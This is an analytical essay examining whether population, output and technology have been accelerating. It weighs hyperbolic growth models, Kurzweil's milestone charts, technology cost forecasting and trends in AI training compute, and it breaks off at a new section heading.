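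In a footnote to their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In the keynote, Narayanan defends the framework only "unless and until" such a break occurs. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he would also significantly change his assessment if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. Such an assistant would show that developers had overcome some of the obstacles to useful products, but it would be weaker evidence about self-improvement.

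## Has growth in population and output been accelerating over the long run?

Roodman and Hanson both draw on the history of economic growth, as do people who expect AI to spread the way electricity did. Writers often conflate three claims about that history. Nobody disputes the first, that population and output grow much faster now than in antiquity. The second, that growth sped up steadily for thousands of years as the world economy got larger, is far less certain, though Kremer's and Roodman's models imply it. Recent population and output totals contradict the third, that growth is still speeding up.

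Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, estimates that population growth was typically close to zero among hunter-gatherers, 0.1% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1750, and 1% a year since then. The 1% rate can't have held for long before the modern era, because counting back at that rate from about 580 million people in 1693 gives a population of two in the third century BCE.

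### How the ancient figures are made

Economists estimate ancient output by multiplying a guess at population by a guess at income per person. For 10,000 BCE, Roodman uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, $400 a year. Most people lived near subsistence until about 1800, so before then his output series is mostly the population series multiplied by a nearly constant income. Hanson used figures from Brad De Long, who, as Newberry explains, inferred ancient incomes from ancient populations using the relationship between population and income per person in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Neither method gives evidence about output that is independent of the population figures.

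The population figures are mostly guesses. Geneticists can estimate when mutations arose and use those dates to infer how past populations grew or shrank, but not yet precisely enough to estimate world totals. Archaeologists can count bones, tools and pots, assuming that more people leave more behind, but such remains decay and cover only some places and periods. Newberry compared six sets of world population estimates and found that all relied on educated guesswork.

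Many of these guesses trace back to Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 book, *Atlas of World Population History*. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who also wrote popular historical atlases. He and Jones half-jokingly admitted to pulling figures out of the sky, though "not often." For the period before 10,000 BCE, they based their estimates partly on the population density of modern gorillas.

Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, worked out how the atlas-makers filled gaps in the population data. Where a country had an early census, they worked backwards from it. Elsewhere they often chose a round number for growth. By their figures, Austria gained exactly 250,000 people in every half-century from 1650 to 1800. They also copied growth rates between countries they thought similar. As a result, Afghanistan has half of Iran's population at every date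 before 1900, and 35% of all countries share one growth figure for the years 1 to 1000. They based medieval Poland's population on how many people they thought such an economy could support, so using the Polish figures to measure the economy is partly circular.

Errors from a shared assumption do not cancel in a world total, whereas independent errors partly would. McEvedy and Jones believed that population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages, and they defended their world total for the year 1 on the grounds that it fit an "exponentially rising curve". On Kremer's figures, which draw on their atlas, population grew by about 0.04% a year before the year 1 and about 0.07% a year from then to 1600, which looks like acceleration. If the true population in the year 1 was 50% larger than their total, both rates would be between 0.04% and 0.05%, and the acceleration would almost disappear.

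An error of that size is quite possible. Guinnane reports that early twentieth-century estimates of the population north of Mexico before European contact ranged from 1.2 million to 18 million, and later research narrowed this only to 1.2 million to 6.1 million. He also shows that poor data can lead to unreliable findings. Economists had used the atlas to conclude that the arrival of the potato raised population in the Old World. The effect was no longer statistically significant when he removed the African countries whose figures the economists had calculated by dividing up regional totals.

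Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, calls the data since the year 1 "of exceptionally good quality" because, he says, independent estimates for 400 to 1850 lie within 10% of their average. But this agreement shows accuracy only if the estimates are independent, and many are not. McEvedy and Jones acknowledged that their world totals matched earlier ones largely by construction. Many of the figures in Maddison's work and in HYDE, a historical database that Newberry considers the best available from 5000 BCE onwards, come from McEvedy and Jones.

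### A long trend or a single change

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, checked the original sources to see whether growth rose with the size of the economy before the twentieth century. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book from decades earlier. He concluded that the evidence is at least as consistent with a one-off change in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution as with a long hyperbolic trend. He does not claim to have ruled out the trend, and thinks people know very little about pre-modern growth rates.

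Kremer's fit to the whole record can't distinguish a long-run acceleration from a single increase in the growth rate. Suppose population had not grown at all before 1700 and had then grown at a steady 2% a year. Fitting the growth equation g = s·y^B to this history would give a B above zero, because the world was more populous in the period when it grew. The fitted curve would reach infinity at some date, even though growth had sped up only once. A researcher therefore has to look for a long-run trend in the data from before industrialisation.

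When Garfinkel fitted the equation to population data up to 1700, he got a B between about −0.2 and 0.5. This range excludes the value of 1 that Kremer's simple model requires. It includes both zero, which means exponential growth, and values close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated for output over the whole record. The test could therefore hardly distinguish a steady growth rate from moderately strong feedback, even with sound figures. Garfinkel gives the result little weight because the figures are not sound.

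Garfinkel put more trust in regional studies in which archaeologists count radiocarbon-dated remains. Many show population rising in a burst within a few thousand years, which the researchers often attribute to intensive farming. He considered these the best-grounded data available and thought they were at least weak evidence against a hyperbolic trend, but he saw about a one in three chance that they can't be used to distinguish the two views at all.

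Garfinkel's other reasons come from economic history. Farming societies grew by clearing land, spreading better crops and acquiring draft animals. Industrial societies also have fossil fuels, widespread education, modern financial and legal institutions, and organised research. Some modern countries have grown very fast after removing a major obstacle such as bad political institutions, and Garfinkel suggests that pre-modern societies faced many such obstacles at once. He cites the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain as one way the change could have started. In that account, expanding trade raised English wages and coal was cheap, so it became worthwhile to invent machines that saved labour by burning fuel. Those inventions made further growth possible, and other countries then adopted them.

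### Christiano's and Roodman's replies

Paul Christiano, whose ideas lie behind much of Scott Alexander's essay on 1960, replied under Garfinkel's post. He accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy, and he showed that the case for acceleration depends on them. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000 times. Even if 300 million people were alive in the year 1, there would have been only about 23,000 in 10,000 BCE, far fewer than the usual guess of about four million, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold increase over the earlier period, which is quite believable, so growth need not have accelerated.

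Christiano replies that this uncertainty removes one piece of evidence for a smooth trend, so people should return to what they thought before they saw it. He thinks the smooth trend was the better starting guess. A history made of three exponentials has three growth rates and two switching dates to adjust, so it should fit well even if it is wrong, and each particular combination deserves a lower starting probability. He also points out that growth clearly kept rising after 1500, where the data are best, and that three exponentials fit this period badly. He suspects people take the idea of two great revolutions seriously mainly because it is familiar.

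Garfinkel replied that a change from one kind of economy to another need not look like two neat exponentials, especially when it spreads unevenly around the world. Maize and potatoes also helped raise population after 1500, and their arrival in the Old World from the Americas was a one-time event. Christiano observed that the many differences between farming and industry make a sudden break harder to explain, since they would all have had to change at about the same time. Garfinkel thinks they did, and that some of the changes caused others.

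The penalty for extra parameters matters, but I would not treat it as decisive. The simpler curve is simple only if one process governed growth for twelve thousand years, which Garfinkel doubts.

Roodman replied to Garfinkel that B = 1 is the wrong thing to test. Growth accelerates with any B above zero, so rejecting Kremer's value doesn't settle whether growth has been accelerating. Garfinkel accepted this. Roodman also objected that nobody can judge which curve fits better without saying how the errors should behave. An S-curve that levelled off in 1950 would "fit" world population if each later excess counted as an error, but those errors would all be in the same direction, which is a sign that the curve is wrong. He added that he was open to the possibility that growth sped up in episodes, and that those episodes are all in the past.

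The two sides disagree more about the past than about the future. Christiano thinks, based on the long-run record, that another acceleration may or may not come soon. Garfinkel thinks that someone who counts two past jumps in growth should consider at least one more jump more likely than not, though this reasoning doesn't show when it would happen.

### Where Roodman's model misses

Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to data up to 1700, simulating many paths from there to 1820, and comparing them with actual output. Output in 1820 was $741 billion, higher than in about 95% of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for 14 dates, each time using only the earlier data. If the model were right, the percentiles of actual output would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Instead, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and output at the four dates since 1990 was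 at low percentiles.

The chance of three such high results in a row somewhere among 14 dates is only about 1%. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. A one-off change would produce much the same pattern, with growth above the old trend during the change and below the extrapolated curve afterwards.

His model does better on a looser test. When he starts 10,000 simulations in 10,000 BCE, actual output stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles. But the simulations vary enormously, and their median date for infinite output is 1527, so output can stay near the middle without following the model closely from one date to the next.

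### Plotting one over population

Yakovenko also finds a break, using population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. His equation for the period before 1700 is

growth rate of N = 1/T + N/C

where N is population and T and C are constants. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As N rises, the second term takes over and growth becomes hyperbolic. After 1700 the same equation fits only with new constants.

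| Period | Pattern | What the fit implies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 3000 BCE | Close to exponential | Population doubles about every 1,900 years |
| 3000 BCE to 1700 | Slowly superexponential | Growth reaches about 0.09% a year |
| 1700 to 2000 | Hyperbolic | Growth jumps to about 0.4% a year, then climbs towards infinity in 2030 |
| Since 2000 | Below the hyperbola | Population turns away from infinity |

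If the earlier pattern had continued, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people instead of 8 billion.

Yakovenko plots 1/N against time to show the period when population growth was hyperbolic. When B is 1, population follows N = C/(t₀ − t), where t₀ is the date at which N would become infinite. Taking the reciprocal gives 1/N = (t₀ − t)/C, a straight line that falls to zero at t₀. An exponential plotted this way flattens out and never reaches zero.

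The world had about 3.0 billion people in 1960 and 5.3 billion in 1990, so 1/N, where N is the population in billions, fell from 0.333 to 0.189. A straight line through those points reaches zero in 2029. By 2023 the line is down to 0.030, which would mean 34 billion people. The actual population was 8.06 billion, so 1/N was 0.124, far above the line. The recent points visibly bend away from the line on a graph of 1/N, but on an ordinary graph of population they still look like part of a steep climb.

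Yakovenko's fit is hardest to reconcile with the long-trend view in the period before 1700. Population rose about 129-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1693, but on his curve its growth rate rose only about 2.5-fold. This corresponds to an average B of about 0.19, well below Kremer's or Roodman's. However, his figures before 1800 come from HYDE, which relies heavily on McEvedy and Jones, who assumed near-constant growth before the late Middle Ages. Part of the early exponential growth in his fit may therefore reflect their assumption.

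The data for the hyperbolic stretch after 1700 are better, especially towards its end, but they don't prove that size was causing growth. Suppose 1% of the world's people belong to a group growing at 2% a year and the rest grow at 0.1%. After 230 years, the fast-growing group makes up over two-fifths of the total, and overall growth has risen from about 0.12% to 0.9% a year, even though neither group has sped up. Industrialisation spreading from country to country could make world growth accelerate in much the same way.

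Yakovenko attributes the break to fossil fuels, and notes that atmospheric carbon dioxide rose in step with population from 1700 to 2000. But this correlation doesn't establish that fossil fuels caused the break, and Garfinkel points out that coal mattered little to growth before the nineteenth century. Coal is therefore a poor explanation for a change around 1700.

### The slowdown since the 1960s

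Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020, but the total kept rising, so the slowdown shows up later in graphs of population than in graphs of its growth rate. Yakovenko's final curve follows the totals closely from 1700 to 2023, yet it implies growth of only 1.4% in 1968 and a peak of about 1.65% in the late 1990s, about thirty years after the actual peak.

This is a reason to doubt his forecast that population will peak in 2030 at 8.23 billion. That is only 2% above the 2023 figure, and at growth of about 1% a year the world would pass the forecast peak in 2025. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s, although it has been moving that date earlier.

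Output growth has slowed less than population growth, partly because countries such as China have been catching up with richer ones, but it has not been accelerating. In Roodman's figures, world output was about $37 trillion in 2000, $50 trillion in 2007 and $74 trillion in 2019. Growth averaged about 4.5% a year in the first seven years and 3.3% in the next twelve, which include the financial crisis. Output doubled over the whole period, which with his B of 0.55 should have raised the growth rate by nearly half.

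Roodman thinks it is hard to know whether the current slowdown is permanent or a pause that might last a century. Earlier slowdowns ended. But anyone who extends the hyperbolic curve from today assumes that growth will return to it, and needs a reason to assume this other than the curve itself.

### What could settle the dispute

Better estimates for the farming era would help most, because the rival curves differ several-fold there. The curves in the table all run from about 4.5 million people in 10,000 BCE to about 580 million in 1693. (Yakovenko's starts slightly lower.)

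| Curve | Population around 4150 BCE | Rise in growth rate, 10,000 BCE to 1693 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (B = 0) | 51 million | none |
| Yakovenko's fit | 31 million | 2.5-fold |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.5 | 15 million | 11-fold |
| Hyperbolic, B = 1 | 9 million | 129-fold |

An estimate accurate to within a factor of two could distinguish the top of the table from the bottom, but not adjacent rows. The evidence for it would have to be independent of McEvedy and Jones. It would also have to cover more than one date, since a plague or a run of good harvests can push population off its trend for centuries.

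Radiocarbon counts from many regions are the most promising source, if archaeologists can show that the counts track population. Christiano doubts that they do in periods when people were changing how they lived and what they left behind, such as the arrival of farming. Researchers could check radiocarbon counts against written population counts where both exist. China has the longest useful population series, which Christiano considers the only existing dataset that should count as evidence by itself.

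Researchers would also need to agree beforehand on what counts as success. Garfinkel has proposed that, with accurate data for 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic allowance for random shocks, the estimate of B should not be significantly below 0.5. A value near zero would favour a single change around the Industrial Revolution.

Statisticians now measure world output every year, so it is easier to check whether growth has begun to accelerate again. If Roodman's exponent still applied, annual growth would rise from 3.3% to about 4.8% by the time output next doubled, whereas under exponential growth it would stay at 3.3%.

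## Do milestone lists and falling costs show that technology is accelerating?

Output statistics measure technology only indirectly, so some writers look for acceleration in technology itself. They either list major events and measure the gaps between them, or track how fast particular products get cheaper. The lists cover billions of years but depend on someone's judgement of what to include. Prices are easier to measure, but few price records go back more than a few decades.

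### The milestone chart

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) plots major events in evolution and technology by how long ago each happened and how many years passed before the next. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. Both axes are logarithmic, meaning each step is a tenfold change, and the points fall close to a straight line.

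Because anyone could choose events to fit such a line, Kurzweil also combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The combined points are more scattered but follow the same line. The physicist Theodore Modis, who had compiled two of the fifteen lists, merged overlapping events into 28 "canonical milestones", ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome.

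### Why such a list points to the present

Suppose people list events from 1 billion, 100 million, 10 million and 1 million years ago, and so on. The gaps between the events are 900 million years, 90 million years, 9 million years, and so on. Each gap is nine-tenths of the earlier event's age, so plotting gap against age on logarithmic axes gives a straight line. The gaps also shrink towards zero in whatever year someone draws the chart. People could produce a list like this just by knowing more about recent events than about distant ones, even if the pace of change had never varied.

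Modis's list comes close to this pattern. *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025) reprints 27 of Modis's dates, starting with the formation of the Milky Way. On average, each milestone is 2.3 times as old as the next. The ratio stays between 1.5 and 4 until the final step, from the transistor era to the internet. The list therefore has slightly fewer than three milestones for every tenfold drop in age, whether the events happened billions of years ago or a few centuries ago.

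Kevin Drum, writing for the *Washington Monthly* in 2005, noticed that Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before the present. He extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly took up the point on his blog, The Technium. In *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he argues that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but this doesn't affect the argument.)

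Kurzweil replied that nobody can validly extend a line on these axes, because a scale of years before the present can't show the future. A forecaster has to use an ordinary time axis and check that nothing will stop the trend. He says the chart shows only that acceleration has happened. This answers Drum, but it means the chart can't supply a date for the singularity. The reply also leaves open whether technology accelerated in the past, since a list shaped by what people remember would give the same line without any acceleration.

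Kelly goes too far, however, in claiming that the graph would look the same from any point in history. If milestones really are accelerating towards 2029, and the gap after each is half the time left until then, they would have been arriving more than a century apart in 1800. An accurate list made in 1800 would include at most one event from the previous two hundred years, and its line would level off instead of heading for zero. On a list shaped by memory, the gaps would keep shrinking right up to 1800. Old lists could therefore help distinguish real acceleration from an effect of memory.

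### Agreement between lists

In his book, Kurzweil argues that the straight line doesn't depend on his own choice of events, because other people's lists show it too. This is a good answer to the charge that he picked events to suit his theory. But most of the compilers were writing in the late twentieth century, and all of them knew far more about recent history than about the distant past. If they all included too many recent events, combining their lists would not correct the error, because combining only cancels errors that point in different directions.

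A more demanding check comes from Alexander Panov, a Russian physicist who compiled his own list without knowing about Modis's. Korotayev found that they had no sources in common, and that Panov relied mainly on Russian scientists. The lists differ considerably, especially for the period between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Korotayev fitted the same formula to both:

milestones per year = C/(T − t)

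Here t is the calendar year, T is the year in which the rate becomes infinite, and C is a constant.

| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones | 27 | 20 |
| C | 2.05 | 1.89 |
| T | 2029 | 2027 |
| Variation explained | 99.89% | 99.91% |

The match makes it very unlikely that the pattern comes from one person's taste or one country's textbooks. But both men were working shortly after 2000, so a tendency to remember recent events better would also give them similar curves and dates.

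The near-perfect fit is less impressive than it looks because the gaps range from billions of years to a few decades. Even if each gap were a random fraction of the event's age, between a third and three-quarters, a simple curve would explain about 99.9% of the variation. The singularity date is less secure than the fit. Panov used a different method on his own list and got 2004, about when he was publishing the work. Korotayev puts little weight on the close agreement between the dates, and he has many criticisms of how the events in both lists were chosen, described and dated.

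The formula also conflicts with Kurzweil's description of the trend. He calls the acceleration exponential and says the rate of major technical change doubles every ten years. Korotayev found that the best exponential curve explains only 28% of the variation in Modis's list. On the hyperbolic curve, the rate doubles whenever the time left until 2029 halves. Doubling takes about 12 years from 2005, close to Kurzweil's figure, but over 500 years from the year 1000, so a ten-year doubling time fits only the recent end of the chart.

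### Why Modis and Korotayev expect a slowdown

Kurzweil uses Modis's milestones to argue that acceleration will continue, but Modis expects an S-curve. According to Korotayev, Modis thinks that complexity was growing fastest around 2000 and that its growth will now slow. A standard S-curve rises fastest at its midpoint, so as much change would still lie ahead as behind. Major inventions would keep arriving, but at longer and longer intervals.

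Korotayev also treats the date from his fit as a sign that acceleration is ending. He points to world population, which followed a similar curve towards 2027 and began to fall below it in the early 1970s. In his view, technological development started to slow at least a few decades before its own mathematical singularity.

*Modelling singularities in macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) rejects the comparison with population. On von Foerster's curve the number of people heads towards infinity, whereas on the milestone curve only the rate of new milestones does, and their total rises slowly for most of the time. Korotayev's formula gives only about 19 new milestones between 2000 and the day before the rate becomes infinite.

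Bellina and colleagues suggest that innovations arise when people or natural processes combine things that already exist. Each new item can join many possible combinations, so it makes further innovations more likely. When they fit this model to the milestone lists, each milestone raises the rate at which new ones arrive by 67% on Modis's list and 84% on Panov's. In continuous time, the total number of innovations reaches infinity at a finite date, but if the process happens in separate steps, growth is still explosive and the total stays finite at every date. The two versions diverge as the singularity approaches, so Bellina and colleagues warn against using the fitted values for long-term forecasts. The model offers a plausible reason for acceleration, but it can't be used to confirm that acceleration happened, because its values come from the disputed lists.

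Slower population growth is also weak evidence that invention has slowed. Population growth slowed largely because people in richer societies had fewer children, which doesn't directly imply that they make fewer discoveries. The milestone lists end in the 1990s, so they can't show whether the pace has changed since.

After the internet milestone, which Modis places in 1995, Korotayev's formula implies new milestones around 2012, 2020 and 2024, and two more by the end of 2027. Someone could name an advance in AI for each date, but without a rule for what counts as a milestone, there would be no way to show whether those advances qualify.

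### Long records of information technology

Measured performance gives better evidence of acceleration than milestones do. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Béla Nagy and colleagues examined six records of data storage, data transmission and computing speed, five of which went back to the nineteenth century. A rising growth rate fitted all six significantly better than a constant one. These results support the upward bend in Kurzweil's chart of 49 machines with measures that don't all depend on transistors.

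Nagy and colleagues questioned whether the growth they observed was sustainable, and their finding covers only information technology.

### Forecasting costs

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected cost records for 66 technologies and kept the 53 that showed statistically significant improvement. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

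log cost this year = log cost last year + drift + random shock

The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper. In a model with a fixed trend line, an unusually expensive year has no lasting effect, because the price should return to the line. In a random walk, next year's change starts from the new price, so the shocks add up. The size of the forecast error follows from this:

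average squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K measures the typical size of the yearly shocks, m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift, and τ is the number of years ahead. The error is measured in logarithms, so it corresponds to a multiple of the price. The τ term comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m term comes from misjudging the drift, and it matters more as the horizon lengthens.

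The table shows the formula's results for two of their longest records. A typical error of 2 means the price may well be twice or half the forecast.

| Years ahead | Transistors: forecast fall | Transistors: typical error | Aluminium: forecast fall | Aluminium: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | 1.3 | 1.02-fold | 1.1 |
| 5 | 12-fold | 1.8 | 1.1-fold | 1.2 |
| 10 | 150-fold | 2.4 | 1.2-fold | 1.3 |
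| 20 | 22,000-fold | 3.9 | 1.5-fold | 1.6 |

A twenty-year forecast of transistor prices could easily be wrong by a factor of four, but prices fall by that much in less than three years at the trend rate. The error for aluminium is smaller but equals more than twenty years of progress. Forecasters can therefore predict fairly accurately when transistors will reach a given price, as long as the underlying trend holds. Actual errors tend to be somewhat larger than those in the table because years of fast or slow progress often come in runs.

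Farmer and Lafond tested the method by going back to past years and forecasting later costs from the five most recent yearly changes at that point. Across 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years ahead, the errors grew with the horizon roughly as their theory predicted, once they allowed for these runs. Some trends broke, but not often enough to make forecasting useless. This is good evidence against the view that technological progress is too irregular to predict.

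It isn't evidence of acceleration, however, because the model assumes a constant average rate of improvement. Many of the records are only 15 or 20 years long, too short to rule out a slow acceleration. On Kurzweil's curve for computing, the growth rate rises by about 1.2% a year. Over a fifteen-year record, an average rate of 50% a year in the first half would rise to about 55% in the second. With shocks as large as those for transistors, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 12 percentage points between the halves. Farmer and Lafond, citing the 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues, suggest that a constant rate may be a good approximation only for up to about fifty years.

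Costs may also fall because manufacturers gain experience as they build more units, a relationship known as Wright's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on Wright's law were only slightly better than those based on time, and that the two usually missed in the same direction. The two methods make nearly the same forecast when production grows steadily. When sales level off, Wright's law predicts a slower fall in price.

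### Computing is an exception

If technology as a whole kept pace with computing, the prices of many other products should have fallen about as fast. The next table converts some of Farmer and Lafond's estimates into percentages. The records cover different periods, so small differences mean little.

| Technology | Average yearly change in cost | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −57% | 10 months |
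| Hard disks | −44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | −39% | 1.4 years |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −36% | 1.5 years |
| Laser diodes | −30% | 1.9 years |
| Solar panels | −10% | 7 years |
| Cars (US) | −8% | 9 years |
| Milk (US) | −2% | 35 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +14% | rising |

Only the first five of the 66 technologies got cheaper by more than 12% a year. A typical improving technology got about 7% cheaper a year. Another 13 showed no clear improvement, and coal cost about as much, after inflation, as it had in 1890. Even these data may overstate how quickly technologies get cheaper, since Farmer and Lafond mainly used whatever records they could find, and products that fail early are less likely to leave a long record.

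Kurzweil could reply that his yearly doublings apply to information technologies, and that other fields speed up once they become a matter of processing information. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology on the list, is an excellent example. He recalls that sceptical biochemists in 1990 thought it impossible to finish transcribing the human genome within fifteen years, because they had just spent a year on one ten-thousandth of it. But solar panels have improved far more slowly than chips, though both are made from semiconductors.

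A forecaster who looks only at the fastest technologies will overestimate how much the rest of the economy gains. Suppose a family spends a tenth of its budget on computing, and computing gets 40% cheaper every year while other prices stay the same. In the first year, the cost of the family's usual purchases falls by 4%. After ten years, computing is almost free, but those purchases cost only about 10% less in total, and further progress in computing can hardly reduce their cost. Families, scientists and manufacturers may find valuable new uses for cheap computing. Those uses could speed up other technologies, but a forecaster has to measure that effect separately.

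Prices also don't fully reflect changes in quality. A modern television does far more than an early one, so the price per set understates progress. A safer power station may look like a step backwards because it costs more. Farmer and Lafond did not correct for this across all their data because it would have taken too much work.

### Signs that invention has slowed

Other counts of invention suggest that progress has slowed. In *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), the physicist Jonathan Huebner counted important innovations listed in a history of science and technology and divided the count by world population. He found that the rate per person peaked in 1873. US patents per person peaked a few decades later.

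Huebner divides innovations by population, which more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovation per person could fall by three-quarters while the yearly total still rose. The total matters more for technological progress because everyone can use the same idea. Huebner's result is a better argument against Kremer's assumption that each person is equally inventive in every period than against acceleration.

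John Smart, who studies accelerating change, replied to Huebner that much recent innovation happens inside machines and software, where people are less likely to notice it. Historians may also need decades to recognise which inventions were important. This would make recent progress look too slow. Modis's and Panov's lists may make it look too fast, because people know recent events in more detail. Both kinds of list depend on judgements about importance, and they support opposite conclusions.

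In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk avoided such judgements by analysing citations of about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it built on. Average disruptiveness fell steeply over several decades, although the number of highly disruptive works stayed fairly stable. This suggests that a growing share of research is incremental, but doesn't show that breakthroughs have become rarer.

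Vincent Holst and colleagues (2024) attributed the decline to a flaw in the data. A work with no recorded references gets the highest possible score if anyone cites it, because its record lists no earlier works that later papers could cite alongside it. Such records are more common among older papers. If they made up 10% of an early sample and 1% of a later one, and all other works scored 0.05 in both, the average would fall from about 0.15 to 0.06 without any change in research. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains after they allow for these records. Until others settle how much of the decline remains, the result is a weak guide to the pace of technology.

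Patent totals don't show clear acceleration either. Bellina and colleagues report that the number of US patents has grown exponentially, but more slowly since about 1860 than before. The number of distinct technology categories rose roughly in a straight line until 1980. But changes in patent law and business strategy can alter these figures without any change in invention.

### What a fair test would need

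To test the milestone lists, researchers could take histories and encyclopaedias published around 1800, 1900 and 2000, and choose the same number of major events from each by a rule set in advance. Extrapolating each list should give roughly the same future date if the acceleration is real, but a date that moves with the year of publication if the acceleration appears only because older events are forgotten. Researchers could also count how many events each book includes from a fixed period, such as the seventeenth century. A large drop in later books would directly measure how much detail is lost over time.

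Korotayev notes that in 1909 Henry Adams calculated one turning point for 1921 and another for 2025. The memory explanation predicts a date close to the time of writing, which fits the first but not the second. This is only weak evidence, because Adams worked from his own theory of historical phases rather than a list of events.

To test whether costs are falling at an accelerating rate, researchers would need to choose technologies before looking at how quickly they improved, include those that stalled, and weight each by how much people spend on it. They would also need units that stay comparable as products change. They could then fit both a constant and a rising rate of improvement to the first part of each record and see which better predicts the rest. The records should cover at least fifty years, because a growth rate that rises by 1.2% a year increases by about 80% over that time,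 which is usually enough to stand out from typical yearly shocks.

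## Does AI progress continue the computing trend?

Computing has become cheaper much faster than most goods, and Kurzweil's forecast depends on AI progressing at the same pace. The record since 2001 is mixed. Computing per dollar has improved more slowly than he expected. Developers have increased the computing they use to train AI systems far faster than computing has become cheaper, mostly by spending more. The best systems began improving faster in 2024, when developers changed how they trained them.

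### Computing per dollar since 2001

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the economist William Nordhaus (2007) estimated that computer performance had improved by a factor of 1.7 trillion to 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. That is 41 to 46 doublings. He found a major break around the Second World War, where Kurzweil's 2001 chart has a smooth upward curve. If nearly all the doublings came in the six decades after the break, they took about 1.3 to 1.5 years each. That pace is close to the straight line Kurzweil described in 2024.

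Under Kurzweil's 2001 formula, computing per dollar should have doubled about once a year between 2006 and 2021, rising roughly 26,500-fold. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) studied 470 graphics processors released in those years, the type of chip developers use to train most AI systems. They found that calculations per second per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, a 64-fold gain. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published the study, later found a doubling time of about 2.1 years for chips used in machine learning, which would give a 140-fold gain over the same period.

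These figures leave out the gain from calculating with fewer digits. Neural networks tolerate rounding errors, so chipmakers added lower-precision circuits that are roughly ten times as fast. Including them raises the gain from 64-fold to 640-fold, or one doubling every 1.6 years. Chipmakers can't repeat this improvement many times, because a number stored in four binary digits can't be shortened much further. Kurzweil was right that computing would keep getting much cheaper, but the measurements don't support his claim that the rate of improvement would keep rising.

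### Where the growth in training compute comes from

Training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a system, roughly followed Moore's law until about 2010 and then grew much faster. Jaime Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, estimated it for more than 100 notable AI systems, the earliest from the 1950s. Before 2010, it doubled about every 20 months. Researchers with fairly constant budgets would have produced a trend like this simply by buying better chips. After about 2010, as neural networks with many layers became successful, it doubled about every six months.

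Epoch AI's more recent estimate for leading language models is about fivefold growth a year. A simple equation helps to separate the causes:

training compute = calculations per second per dollar of chips × dollars' worth of chips × seconds of training

If computing per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, the first factor grows 1.39-fold a year. Epoch estimated that training runs lengthened about 1.2-fold a year from 2010. The value of the chips in use must then grow by 5/(1.39 × 1.2), or about threefold a year. Because the factors multiply, the table measures each one's share by its logarithm.

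| Cause | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips | 1.4-fold | 20% |
| Longer training runs | 1.2-fold | 11% |
| More money tied up in chips | 3.0-fold | 68% |
| Total | 5-fold | 100% |

Developers pay both for more chips and for using them longer, so in this calculation spending accounts for about four-fifths of the growth, though the split is approximate. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Ben Cottier and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of chips and energy for the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, while the table implies 3.6-fold. At 2.4-fold, spending would explain just over half of a fivefold increase, and lower-precision arithmetic and better use of each chip could explain some of the rest. Cheaper chips alone account for only about a fifth on either estimate.

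Spending on training runs can't outgrow the economy for long. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A $1 billion cost that grows 2.4-fold a year reaches $1.1 trillion, about 1% of world output, in eight years, or in five and a half years if it grows 3.6-fold a year. Training runs can't keep getting longer either. Epoch researchers argued in 2022 that a run of more than 14 or 15 months makes little sense, because a competitor who started later with better chips and methods would overtake it.

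Once spending grows only as fast as the economy and training runs stop getting longer, compute per run would grow about 1.4-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster. The evidence therefore supports the role that Kurzweil's 2001 model gives to budgets, but not his assumption that budgets can keep growing so fast.

### Doing more with the same computing

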